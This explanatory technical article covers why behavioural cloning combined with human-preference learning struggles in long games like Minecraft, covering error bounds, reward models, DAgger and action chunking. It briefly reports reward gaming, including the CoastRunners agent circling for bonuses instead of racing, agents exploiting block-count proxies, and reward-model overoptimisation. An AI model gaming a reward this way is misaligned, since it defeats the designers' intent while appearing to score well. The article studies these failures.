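# Limits of combining behavioural cloning with learning from human preferences in complex games

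## What is combined, and why is it tried in games?

Behavioural cloning and learning from human preferences are two ways to train an agent (a program that acts step by step in an environment) when nobody can supply a usable score for the task. In behavioural cloning, a neural network trains on recordings of people until it can predict what a person would do next. In learning from preferences, people watch pairs of recordings of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one, and training moves the agent towards the behaviour they picked. Researchers often combine the two by cloning first and then adjusting the clone with preferences. Much of the evidence on this hybrid comes from video games, and some of the most demanding tests are in Minecraft.

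The usual way to train a game-playing agent is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This has worked very well in Go and StarCraft, where the rules settle who has won. It works badly when the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to raise its score by circling forever to pick up bonus items, without ever finishing the race.

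### One task: build a waterfall and photograph it

In Minecraft, the player walks through a landscape made of blocks, which can be dug up and placed elsewhere. In one task from the MineRL BASALT competitions, hosted by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, the agent starts in steep hills with a bucket of water, 20 cobblestones, a stone pickaxe and a stone shovel. It has to make a beautiful waterfall, walk to a place with a good view of it, point the camera and press Escape. Minecraft has no photographs, so the agent's view when it presses Escape counts as a picture of the waterfall.

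At each step the agent receives an observation, here a colour image of 640 by 360 pixels showing what a player would see. It then takes an action, which consists of the keys to hold down and how far to move the mouse. The policy is the function that chooses the action from the observations so far, here a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent presses Escape, dies or runs out of time.

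The game takes 20 such steps a second. The waterfall task allows five minutes, so an episode can run to 6,000 steps. The number of decisions in an episode is its horizon. People take an average of 84 seconds to finish the waterfall task, or about 1,700 decisions, according to *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a public dataset of recorded play on these tasks. A person might describe the task in four stages (climb, pour, walk back, look), but the policy has to make about 1,700 decisions to complete it.

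### Copying the human

A demonstration is a recording of a person playing, with the observation and the action at every step. Behavioural cloning treats each step as a small prediction problem: given what the player had seen up to now, which action did the player take? Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the largest cloning effort in Minecraft discussed here, minimise the standard loss for this problem, the negative log-likelihood of the action:

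$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with network weights $\theta$, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the human's recorded action. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the human's action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the total loss over all recordings.

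This is ordinary supervised learning, so nobody has to run the game during training. That is also a limitation, because every $o_t$ in the formula comes from a person's play and the network never has to deal with the results of its own choices. The formula also has no term for whether the policy makes a waterfall. Suppose the press that empties the bucket takes up one step in 1,700, and the policy gives it a probability of only 0.01. This adds less than 0.003 per step to the loss averaged over the episode. A policy can therefore have a fairly low loss and still fail to empty the bucket.

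### Adjusting the copy with preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the present form of the preference stage, the second phase of training, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots from human comparisons, without demonstrations or access to the true reward. A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) created the hybrid in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* when they added behavioural cloning before this stage. The preference stage repeats a cycle of four steps.

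Training begins by running the cloned policy in the game and recording what happens. The program samples actions from the policy's probabilities, so two runs from the same starting point will differ, and people can judge the differences.

Next, a person watches two recordings and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. The program discards pairs that cannot be compared. The recordings are short clips, lasting one to two seconds in Christiano and colleagues' work and 25 agent steps, about 1.7 seconds, in Ibarz and colleagues' work. One reason to ask for a choice instead of a score is that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on artificial tasks.

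The answers then train a reward model, a second neural network that takes in the agent's behaviour and puts out a number, in place of the reward that nobody could write. No annotator ever supplies such a number, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of the reward model's outputs over a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

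$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The right-hand form shows that the prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' Elo points to estimate how often one will beat the other. The right-hand form also appears in *RENEW* (2026), a paper that uses preferences to repair learned simulators.

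Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable. For the pair with a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring clip and 1.31 if they chose the other. In the second case, the adjustment pulls the two scores together or reverses their order. Over a clip of 25 steps, a gap of 1 averages 0.04 per step. The annotator has not indicated which steps account for the gap, so the reward model has to learn that from many comparisons.

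Two adjustments to the formula matter in practice. The Bradley–Terry prediction approaches certainty as the gap between scores grows, but people occasionally press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random, which caps any prediction at 95%. The zero point of the reward is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to both scores does not change the prediction. Ibarz and colleagues shifted and rescaled the reward model's outputs every 100,000 agent steps, because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of its rewards.

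The last step is reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output standing in for a game score. Most versions subtract a KL penalty, a cost for behaving differently from an earlier policy, usually the one that imitation produced. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective in its form for language models. For a game it becomes

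$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)}\right]$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen earlier policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier policy took some action with probability 0.2 and the new one takes it with probability 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.39, so each use of that action costs $1.39\beta$, and the change pays only if it brings in more learned reward than that.

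Researchers have given two reasons for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. Baker and colleagues, who used a hand-written reward in Minecraft, wanted to protect skills in the cloned policy that the reward had not yet reinforced. With a large $\beta$, however, the policy stays close to the clone, including the clone's faults. Some versions of the hybrid omit the penalty. Ibarz and colleagues instead kept training on the demonstrations alongside the reward, with a loss that favours the expert's actions over others.

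After each update, the changed policy plays, people compare its new recordings, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set of answers. Projects schedule these steps differently. Christiano and colleagues ran them all continuously and in parallel. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting every label from the original policy before reinforcement learning began, which is simpler to run but gives the reward model no examples of the policy's later behaviour.

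### What each half should supply

Cloning should supply competence, because random exploration in a game like Minecraft produces almost no behaviour worth comparing. A player who already faces a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps to collect a wooden log. Baker and colleagues point out that a policy that presses the button with probability one half at each step has one chance in $2^{60}$ of doing this, roughly one in a billion billion. Preferences cannot help such a policy much, because an annotator who sees two clips of an agent flailing beside a tree has no grounds for choosing either. Ibarz and colleagues describe this as a problem of coverage, in which the annotator can give little useful feedback because the agent's behaviour varies too little.

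Human preferences provide information slowly, at a few hundred bits an hour from each person. A choice between two clips provides at most one bit, while a player making a Minecraft demonstration records 20 full actions every second.

Experiments in the console game Bleeding Edge show more clearly what each stage of training contributes. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied the game's opening moments, when a player takes about ten seconds to cross a small island to one of three pads that launch the player into the match. An agent that acts at random never reaches a pad. An agent cloned from 9,875 hours of general play reached a pad in 56% of attempts, and further cloning on 300 hand-picked successful recordings raised this to 89%.

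Cloning taught the agent to get to a pad, but it still went to all three, because people do. The preference stage gives a designer a way to make the agent favour one pad, such as the left. In this study, a program made the comparisons, using a fixed rule that favoured the chosen pad. Jelley and colleagues also tried a KL penalty but found it unnecessary, probably because they updated only the last layer of the network, so the policy could not change much.

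The waterfall task is similar. Recorded players build both good and dull waterfalls, and some of the contractors who made the BEDD recordings built a waterfall and then stood looking at it without ending the episode. A cloned policy learns from all of these recordings alike, but an annotator can see at once that one view is better than another, or that an agent should have stopped.

Preferences can also come from annotators who are not experts, because judging play takes less skill than playing. They can be used even when nobody could demonstrate the behaviour, as with a simulated robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Training on a reward also avoids a limit of pure imitation, which can hardly produce a policy much better than the people it imitates.

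### Why games, and why these four tasks

Games are convenient for this research because many people play them, a recording can capture everything the player saw and pressed, and failed experiments do no damage. Atari games also have a true score, which researchers can hide from the agent and later use to check the learned reward, as Ibarz and colleagues did. Studios can also use agents that play in a particular style, for instance as opponents or teammates.

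Atari scores can make a method look better than it is, though. Losing often ends the game, so an agent that just stays alive tends to score well. Shah and colleagues cite agents driven by curiosity alone that got high Atari scores without ever seeing a reward. They also cite a result on Hopper, a simulated robot, in which a constant reward unrelated to the task produced about a third of expert performance. Part of the goal is already built into environments like these. The organisers of BASALT picked Minecraft because players pursue so many different aims in it that an agent cannot infer the intended one from the game alone.

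*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a review of the 2022 competition, reprints the instructions and time limits for the four tasks. The average human times below come from BEDD.

| Task | What the agent must do | Limit | Average human attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Starting on a plain, find a cave without digging down from the surface, and press Escape inside it | 3,600 steps (3 minutes) | 60 seconds |
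| Make a waterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and press Escape | 6,000 steps (5 minutes) | 84 seconds |
| Build an animal pen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, with a gate, without harming the village | 6,000 steps (5 minutes) | 119 seconds |
| Build a village house | Build a house in the village's own style in a suitable place, without harming the village, then turn slowly to show the walls and roof | 14,400 steps (12 minutes) | 391 seconds |

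None of the four tasks comes with a reward function. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that they built the tasks around concepts that a program cannot easily identify. By contrast, an introductory task that the organisers added in 2022, making a diamond shovel, simply gives points for each new item obtained on the way to the shovel. The inventory does not show whether a view is scenic or whether a house fits the style of its neighbours, which varies with the landscape. The requirement to act "without harming the village" rules out damaging houses and farms, attacking villagers and stealing animals from existing pens.

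A designer could reward an agent for something measurable in place of the real aim. Milani and colleagues count right-button clicks in the BEDD recordings as a rough measure of blocks placed, with a peak of around 180 for a house. They warn against training on such counts, which an agent can easily exploit. An agent would get the same reward for piling 180 blocks in a heap as for building a house with them.

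Writing a reward by hand may have been possible, and the competition rules allowed it. But they forbade reading the state of the world out of the simulator, so the reward would have to be computed from pixels and a little inventory information. In the LessWrong discussion of *BASALT*, the post announcing the benchmark, one reader objected that the waterfall task looked solvable without machine learning, given a massive amount of work. An organiser replied that the team had tried to think of hand-written solutions and had dropped a couple of candidate tasks on those grounds, and expected that building a system that learns would be quicker for the rest. The objection has some merit, since the winners in both years scripted parts of their agents' behaviour by hand, though a script for placing fence posts is much easier to write than a formula that recognises a good pen.

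BASALT's organisers therefore had people watch videos of two agents and choose the one that had done the task better. Reward models are trained on the same kind of judgement, so BASALT is a natural test of combining behavioural cloning with learning from human preferences.

### Where the pipeline can fail

Each step relies on something that a long game can upset:

- Cloning covers the situations that people reached. The policy's own mistakes lead it into others, and this mismatch between training and use is distribution shift. If the policy errs more often there, the mistakes feed on one another, which is compounding error, and a horizon of thousands of steps leaves plenty of room for it.
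- The cloning loss gives a decisive key press the same weight as any other step.
- The reward model trains on recordings of one policy and then scores a policy that keeps changing. Reward model drift is the growing gap between its scores and human judgement. Overoptimisation is the point at which pushing the score higher makes the true behaviour worse.
- A clip of a second or two shows very little of a twelve-minute task, and whether a move was good may depend on what happens minutes later.
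- Reinforcement learning alters the same network that holds the cloned skills, and can wipe out a skill before the agent gets far enough to need it. A skill that the clone never displays cannot win a comparison in the first place.
- Comparisons take up people's working time, and people disagree.

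## Why do a copied player's small errors grow over a long game?

Compounding error starts when one wrong action takes the cloned policy into a situation that no recording covers. Errors then build up at a rate that depends on the length of the episode and on whether a player can undo a mistake. More recent work suggests that the rate also depends on whether the actions are key presses or continuous movements.

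### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the harm from copying errors can grow with the square of the horizon. The expert is the person who made the demonstrations, however well that person plays. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 means a completely wasted step. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the average chance, over the situations the expert reaches, that the policy picks a different action from the expert. Ross and Bagnell assume nothing about what follows an error, so every later step may cost as much as 1.

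The derivation is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation that the expert could have reached. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate at that step. After that the policy may lose everything that remains, which is at most 1 for each of $T-t+1$ steps. Adding this up over an episode of $T$ steps gives

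$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, $\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert.

A longer episode offers more chances to make an error, and each error can affect more of the remaining steps. If a policy errs once in 100,000 steps and any error ruins the rest of the game, it loses about 5 steps on average in an episode of 1,000 steps and about 480 in an episode of 10,000. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the theorem and pointed to constructed problems where the loss grows with the square of the horizon, so ruling out quadratic growth requires extra assumptions.

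Minecraft episodes are long enough for this to matter a great deal. Suppose a policy makes one error per 1,000 steps, independently at each step. The chance of an episode with no error is then $0.999^T$:

| Episode | Steps | Chance of no error | Error rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall, average human time | 1,680 | 19% | 1 in 2,400 |
| Cave, full time limit | 3,600 | 2.7% | 1 in 5,200 |
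| Waterfall or animal pen, full time limit | 6,000 | 0.25% | 1 in 8,700 |
| House, average human time | 7,820 | 0.04% | 1 in 11,300 |
| House, full time limit | 14,400 | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 20,800 |

If the first error ruined the rest of the episode, this policy would play well for about 1,000 steps on average, or 50 seconds of the twelve-minute house task. The theorem gives no useful guarantee at this error rate, because its bound for the house task, $\varepsilon T^2$, is 207,360 wasted steps and the episode has only 14,400.

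### Errors that a player can undo

These figures overstate the danger, because most mistakes in Minecraft are not fatal. A player can dig up a misplaced block, turn the camera back or scoop spilled water back into the bucket. Many differences from the expert, such as setting off a twentieth of a second late, are not mistakes. The agent Lumine 2 gets through day-long playthroughs, which would be practically impossible if every slip ended the attempt.

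Ross and colleagues measured how forgiving a task is with a number $u$. It is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Their bound is

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the policy's error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The proof starts with the policy playing the whole episode and hands one more step at a time to the expert, working back from the end. Each handover changes the cost by at most $u$, and only when the two would have acted differently. If putting an error right takes one second, or 20 steps, the policy with one error per 1,000 steps wastes 288 steps of the house task. That is about 14 seconds out of twelve minutes.

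Some errors can't be undone, such as dying or pressing Escape too early. An agent that has killed a villager has harmed the village, however good the house it builds afterwards. A policy that pressed Escape with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 at every step would end 76% of its attempts at the house before the twelve minutes were up. When errors can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left in the episode, and the bound becomes quadratic again.

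In the linear bound, $u$ describes how well the *expert* could recover, but $\varepsilon_\pi$ depends on how well the *policy* acts after its own mistakes. Cloning does not ensure that the policy acts well then, because the recordings may contain no such situations. In the platform game Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues cloned a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle. It needed only a single jump to get free, but it had never had an example of jumping from that position.

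More demonstrations of the same kind did not help. The clone's average distance levelled off as recordings accumulated. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a cloned driver kept falling off the track at the same rate however many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were all very similar. The game put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, so the driver could recover from these errors too.

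### Asking the expert about the agent's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with ordinary cloning, then has the clone play while the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The program adds these answers to the original recordings, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats the process. Over the rounds, the training set includes more of the situations that the policies actually reach. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one policy satisfies the linear bound, up to a constant, with $\varepsilon_\pi$ replaced by the lowest average error any single policy could achieve on the collected situations.

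In Super Tux Kart, where each round added one lap of about 1,000 data points, the DAgger policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the DAgger policy travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the expert also took the controls for part of the time in early rounds, probably because a stuck Mario fills the dataset with thousands of near-identical situations, and an expert who sometimes frees him produces more varied ones.

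The Mario expert was a program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could choose actions for thousands of game states without tiring. No such program exists for building a beautiful waterfall, and a person would find the labelling awkward. Labelling live would mean pressing the right keys 20 times a second while the screen responded to the agent's actions instead. People steer by watching the effect of their own movements, so these labels would probably be poor. Labelling a paused recording at five seconds a frame would take more than eight hours for one five-minute episode. The person would also have to guess what the agent was trying to build before deciding on its next move.

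Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (*Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning*, 2020) considered using DAgger in an earlier MineRL competition, in 2019, where agents had to work towards a diamond. They ruled it out because they had no expert to ask and the rules forbade extra data. Their agent used cloning alone and came fifth out of 40 entrants.

A variant, HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), suits fast games better. A person watches the policy play and takes over when it gets into trouble, and the takeover becomes a new demonstration. The person now has working controls and acts only where the policy needs help. But somebody has to watch the whole episode, and if they react late, the recording won't include the moment when the policy should have acted differently.

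### Demonstrating recovery

Ordinary demonstrations show little recovery from mistakes because people try to record clean successes. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, include any recovery. It also reports that state-of-the-art systems trained on over 5,000 demonstrations of hanging a T-shirt with two robot arms succeed only about 75% of the time.

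Hu and colleagues changed what the human does after taking over. In HG-DAgger, the person usually continues the task from wherever the policy got stuck. In their method, the person first moved the robot back to a familiar position and then completed the current part of the task. The episode ended there, so the data excluded later stages reached through a mixture of human and policy control. They used the same training loss as in cloning. On three real two-armed tasks and one simulated assembly task, the method beat the previous best results with a tenth of the data and collection time. It also improved faster with more data than HG-DAgger did.

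Their explanation is that going back is easier to learn than going forward. For example, a shirt can lie on a table in many acceptable ways, but it has to go on the hanger in more or less one. A policy that can return to a good starting position can try again. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. Their trained policies did succeed more often when they made more recoveries.

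These were robot tasks, but building in Minecraft has a similar structure. An agent that puts a fence post in the wrong place can dig it up and be back where it was. The approach does not help when the agent presses Escape too early, because that error can only be avoided.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) studied an easier way to get recovery data, which is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings. The recordings then show how the expert handles small deviations. They proved that this prevents the worst kind of error growth in continuous control without repeatedly questioning the expert. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as more advanced methods that go back to the expert. A game could similarly nudge the player's mouse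 now and then, although small nudges would not produce larger failures, such as a player trapped in a hole.

### Does a longer horizon have to hurt?

In Ross and Bagnell's theorem, $\varepsilon$ is simply given. The table above likewise kept it at one in 1,000 for every length of episode. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how small training can make the errors, and found that the horizon can drop out altogether. They analysed cloning with the log loss, the negative log-likelihood that Minecraft policies commonly use. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

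$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can bring, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training chooses among, and $n$ is the number of recorded episodes. The most important property of the bound is that it does not depend on the episode length $T$. With a million candidate policies, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 1,400 recordings guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, whether an episode lasts a minute or an hour. A neural network can represent vastly more than a million policies, so the figure of 1,400 means little for Minecraft.

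The result comes from analysing whole episodes. The log loss summed over a recording is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Foster and colleagues used this to bound the chance that policy and expert disagree *anywhere* in an episode. That chance is the same whether one follows the expert's play or the policy's, because the two are identical until they first disagree. A disagreement can lower the total reward by at most $R$. Longer recordings also contain more decisions to learn from, so under these conditions the error rate per step can fall as episodes get longer. This is consistent with the older theorem, which assumes a fixed error rate.

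How far this carries over to Minecraft depends on the conditions:

- One network has to choose the actions at every step, instead of a separate one for each step. Game policies meet this condition.
- The total reward has to stay bounded as episodes get longer. A single verdict on the finished waterfall meets this. A reward that adds up at every step does not, and the gap then grows in proportion to $T$.
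- The expert has to be deterministic for the formula above. People are not, and for them the gap shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. The horizon still drops out if there is a single verdict.
- The set of candidate policies has to include the expert's own. Theorists call this realisability.

The doubtful assumption is realisability, which requires that the network can represent the human player's policy. People act on memories, plans and knowledge that the network does not receive. Kanervisto and colleagues' agent chose its actions from one 64 by 64 pixel image and a list of items. If some error rate $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ remains no matter how much data there is, the standard bound for cloning contains the term $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which grows with the horizon $T$. With a reward at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the term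 is quadratic in $T$. Foster and colleagues showed that a stricter measure of the misfit removes the factor of $T$, but they left the problem of misfit largely open.

Their experiments ensured realisability by using a neural network as the expert and giving the imitator the same architecture. In the Atari game BeamRider, the imitator's shortfall got slightly smaller as episodes grew longer, and on a simulated walking robot it stayed about the same. In a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences need a more complicated expert, the shortfall grew. These results support the theory, but BeamRider is very different from Minecraft, where a longer task usually involves more stages, not just more repetition.

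Foster and colleagues also proved that no method of questioning the expert, DAgger included, can beat log-loss cloning in general under these conditions. But they found special cases where questioning helps. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to predict, but any mistake in it is easy to correct at the next step. Cloning needs many recordings to learn the first move, while DAgger can skip it and learn the correction. A player choosing where to build a house may be a little like this, since the site is hard to predict but a bad one is easy to abandon.

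### Continuous actions are worse

The horizon-free result relies on the policy being able to match the expert's action exactly. It can do this for a key, which is either down or up, but its steering angle will always be off by some small amount, and this error can grow as the game continues. An error of 0.001 that doubles at every step exceeds 1 after ten steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can grow even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. In their examples, the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator has a larger error in play than on the expert's recordings, and the ratio between the two grows exponentially with the number of steps. Adding the same random noise in every situation does not help.

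The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert, that cannot be told apart from the recordings. Each expert's behaviour is safe in its own world and unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert badly, and any other choice lets small errors explode in at least one of the worlds. If the system itself can be unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of expert recordings can avoid this problem.

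This result concerns the hardest cases. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that cloning avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. In their stable examples, more complicated policies can avoid it too, including those whose randomness varies with the situation and those that commit to several actions at once.

Minecraft agents sit between the two theories. Their keys are discrete, but the mouse moves continuously, and designers usually sort its movements into a few bins. Kanervisto and colleagues used three options per axis. Any movement of more than one degree became a turn at a fixed two degrees per step, so a quick flick of 30 degrees and a slow drift got the same label. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analysed this kind of rounding. For an expert with some randomness, they bound the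 gap, up to a constant factor, by

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; T^2\,\varepsilon_q$$

where $\varepsilon_q$ is the average distance between the action that the expert took and the one that stands for its bin. More recordings shrink the left-hand term but leave the rounding term alone. The growth is quadratic at worst, not exponential. They also found that simple bins are safer than codes that a network learns, which can look accurate on the expert's recordings and still fail badly in play.

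So the exponential lower bound does not carry over directly to keyboard and binned mouse control. Cao and Xie's bound comes closest to fitting this setting, but it is only a guide. It assumes that the effect of a wrong action fades with time, but a camera turned five degrees too far stays that far off until the agent turns it back. It also assumes that the policy behaves similarly in similar situations, which is hard to guarantee near a cliff edge.

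### Committing to several actions at once

Robotics has largely settled on a practical response called action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before making another. The usual explanation is that this shortens the horizon. With chunks of 20 steps, the house task has 720 decisions instead of 14,400. Zhang and colleagues gave a different theoretical explanation. They proved that chunking prevents exponential error growth in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance. A policy that reacts at every step can destabilise such a system, but a long enough chunk gives it time to settle.

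In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested the horizon explanation, which is that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions a policy makes. They used "delayed policies", which choose a fresh action at every step but from an observation several steps old. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so if the explanation were right, the delay should not help. On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, an ordinary policy succeeded 69% of the time, a chunking policy 89% and a delayed policy 94%.

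Old observations can help because they predate the latest errors and so look more like the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues proved that, for smooth deterministic systems, a delay of $k$ steps gives the same bound on error growth as a chunk of $k$ steps. In the worst case, an ordinary policy's error grows like $2^T$, and either method reduces this to $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For $T=100$ and $k=20$, this is a reduction from about $10^{30}$ to about four million.

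The delay did not explain all of chunking's advantage. On a hard tool-hanging task, the delayed policy reached 52% and chunking 75%. Picking a random delay at every step raised the delayed policy's result to 72%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy also works like a committee, because it learns to predict each action from many different moments.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on memory. People pause, keep count and follow plans, but a policy that receives only the last frame or two has no record of how long it has waited. It can reproduce the pause by carrying out a whole chunk of actions blind, without using new frames. When the researchers replaced the demonstrators with programs that reacted only to the current scene, policies generally did best with no blind execution. Using HG-DAgger to reduce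 compounding errors on a furniture-assembly task changed the best chunk length much less than changing the demonstrator did. Blind execution stopped helping when policies received a long enough record of past frames.

The findings do not fully agree. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped on the tool-hanging task even when the demonstrator had no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect this was because the training set was small or because the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. Lazzati and colleagues found little relation, across tasks, between how much the demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunking helped. Compounding error and memory probably both play a part, but it now seems unlikely that chunking works simply by reducing the number of decisions.

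All of this evidence comes from continuous control, mostly of robot arms. In Minecraft, an agent walking through a chunk of 20 steps would move for a second without looking, covering about four blocks, and could go over a cliff. Kanervisto and colleagues used a similar but milder technique, repeating each action for four steps, or a fifth of a second. If Zeng and colleagues are right, a policy that sees a long history of frames, like VPT's, should gain less from longer chunks.

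### What a preference stage can repair

The preference stage starts by letting the policy play, so its training data include the policy's own mistakes. If the agent keeps getting stuck against a wall, some clips will show it stuck, and an annotator can prefer those in which it gets free. This can lower $\varepsilon_\pi$, the error rate in the linear bound, without anyone having to supply the right key press 20 times a second.

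Comparisons can also show which errors matter, whereas the cloning loss treats a late step and an early press of Escape alike. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to interact with the environment to find out which of its mistakes are harmful. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem in which feedback on how much harm each action does helps enormously if it covers situations the learner reaches itself, but does not help if it is added to the expert's recordings. This is a good argument for devoting some of the human effort to the agent's own play, even when more demonstrations are available.

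However, a comparison gives the policy less information than a takeover. When a person takes the controls and jumps, the policy gets an example of the jump, but with comparisons it has to jump by chance before anyone can prefer that attempt. This is easier in short attempts, such as the ten-second runs of the Bleeding Edge agents, than in a twelve-minute build.

The reward model also has to be accurate in situations where the policy makes mistakes, which are often the ones annotators have seen least. For example, if the agent falls into a hole beside its waterfall and the reward model gives the view a high score because water fills the screen, reinforcement learning will make the fall more likely.

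## What does copying get wrong even with plenty of data?

Apart from compounding error, cloning can teach a policy the wrong rule even for situations in the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind may not correct it. In games this happens in four ways. The policy may predict an action from a by-product of that action, it may lack information the player had, it may copy poor players along with good ones, and it may miss the rare key presses that decide an episode.

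### Predicting an action from its own by-products

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, because the two go together in the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it can't prompt the network to start braking. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake from the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives better.

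In a game, the input that misleads a cloned policy is usually its own previous move. Players hold keys down, so if a player changes keys once a second in a game that runs at 20 steps per second, a rule that repeats the last action is right at 19 steps out of 20. A policy that follows this rule never changes keys, so it is wrong at every step where the player does. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

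De Haan and colleagues reproduced the problem in three Atari games by printing the previous action as a small number on the screen. All the policies had almost no error on expert play held out from training. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, where a policy given the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one without them, but covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions.

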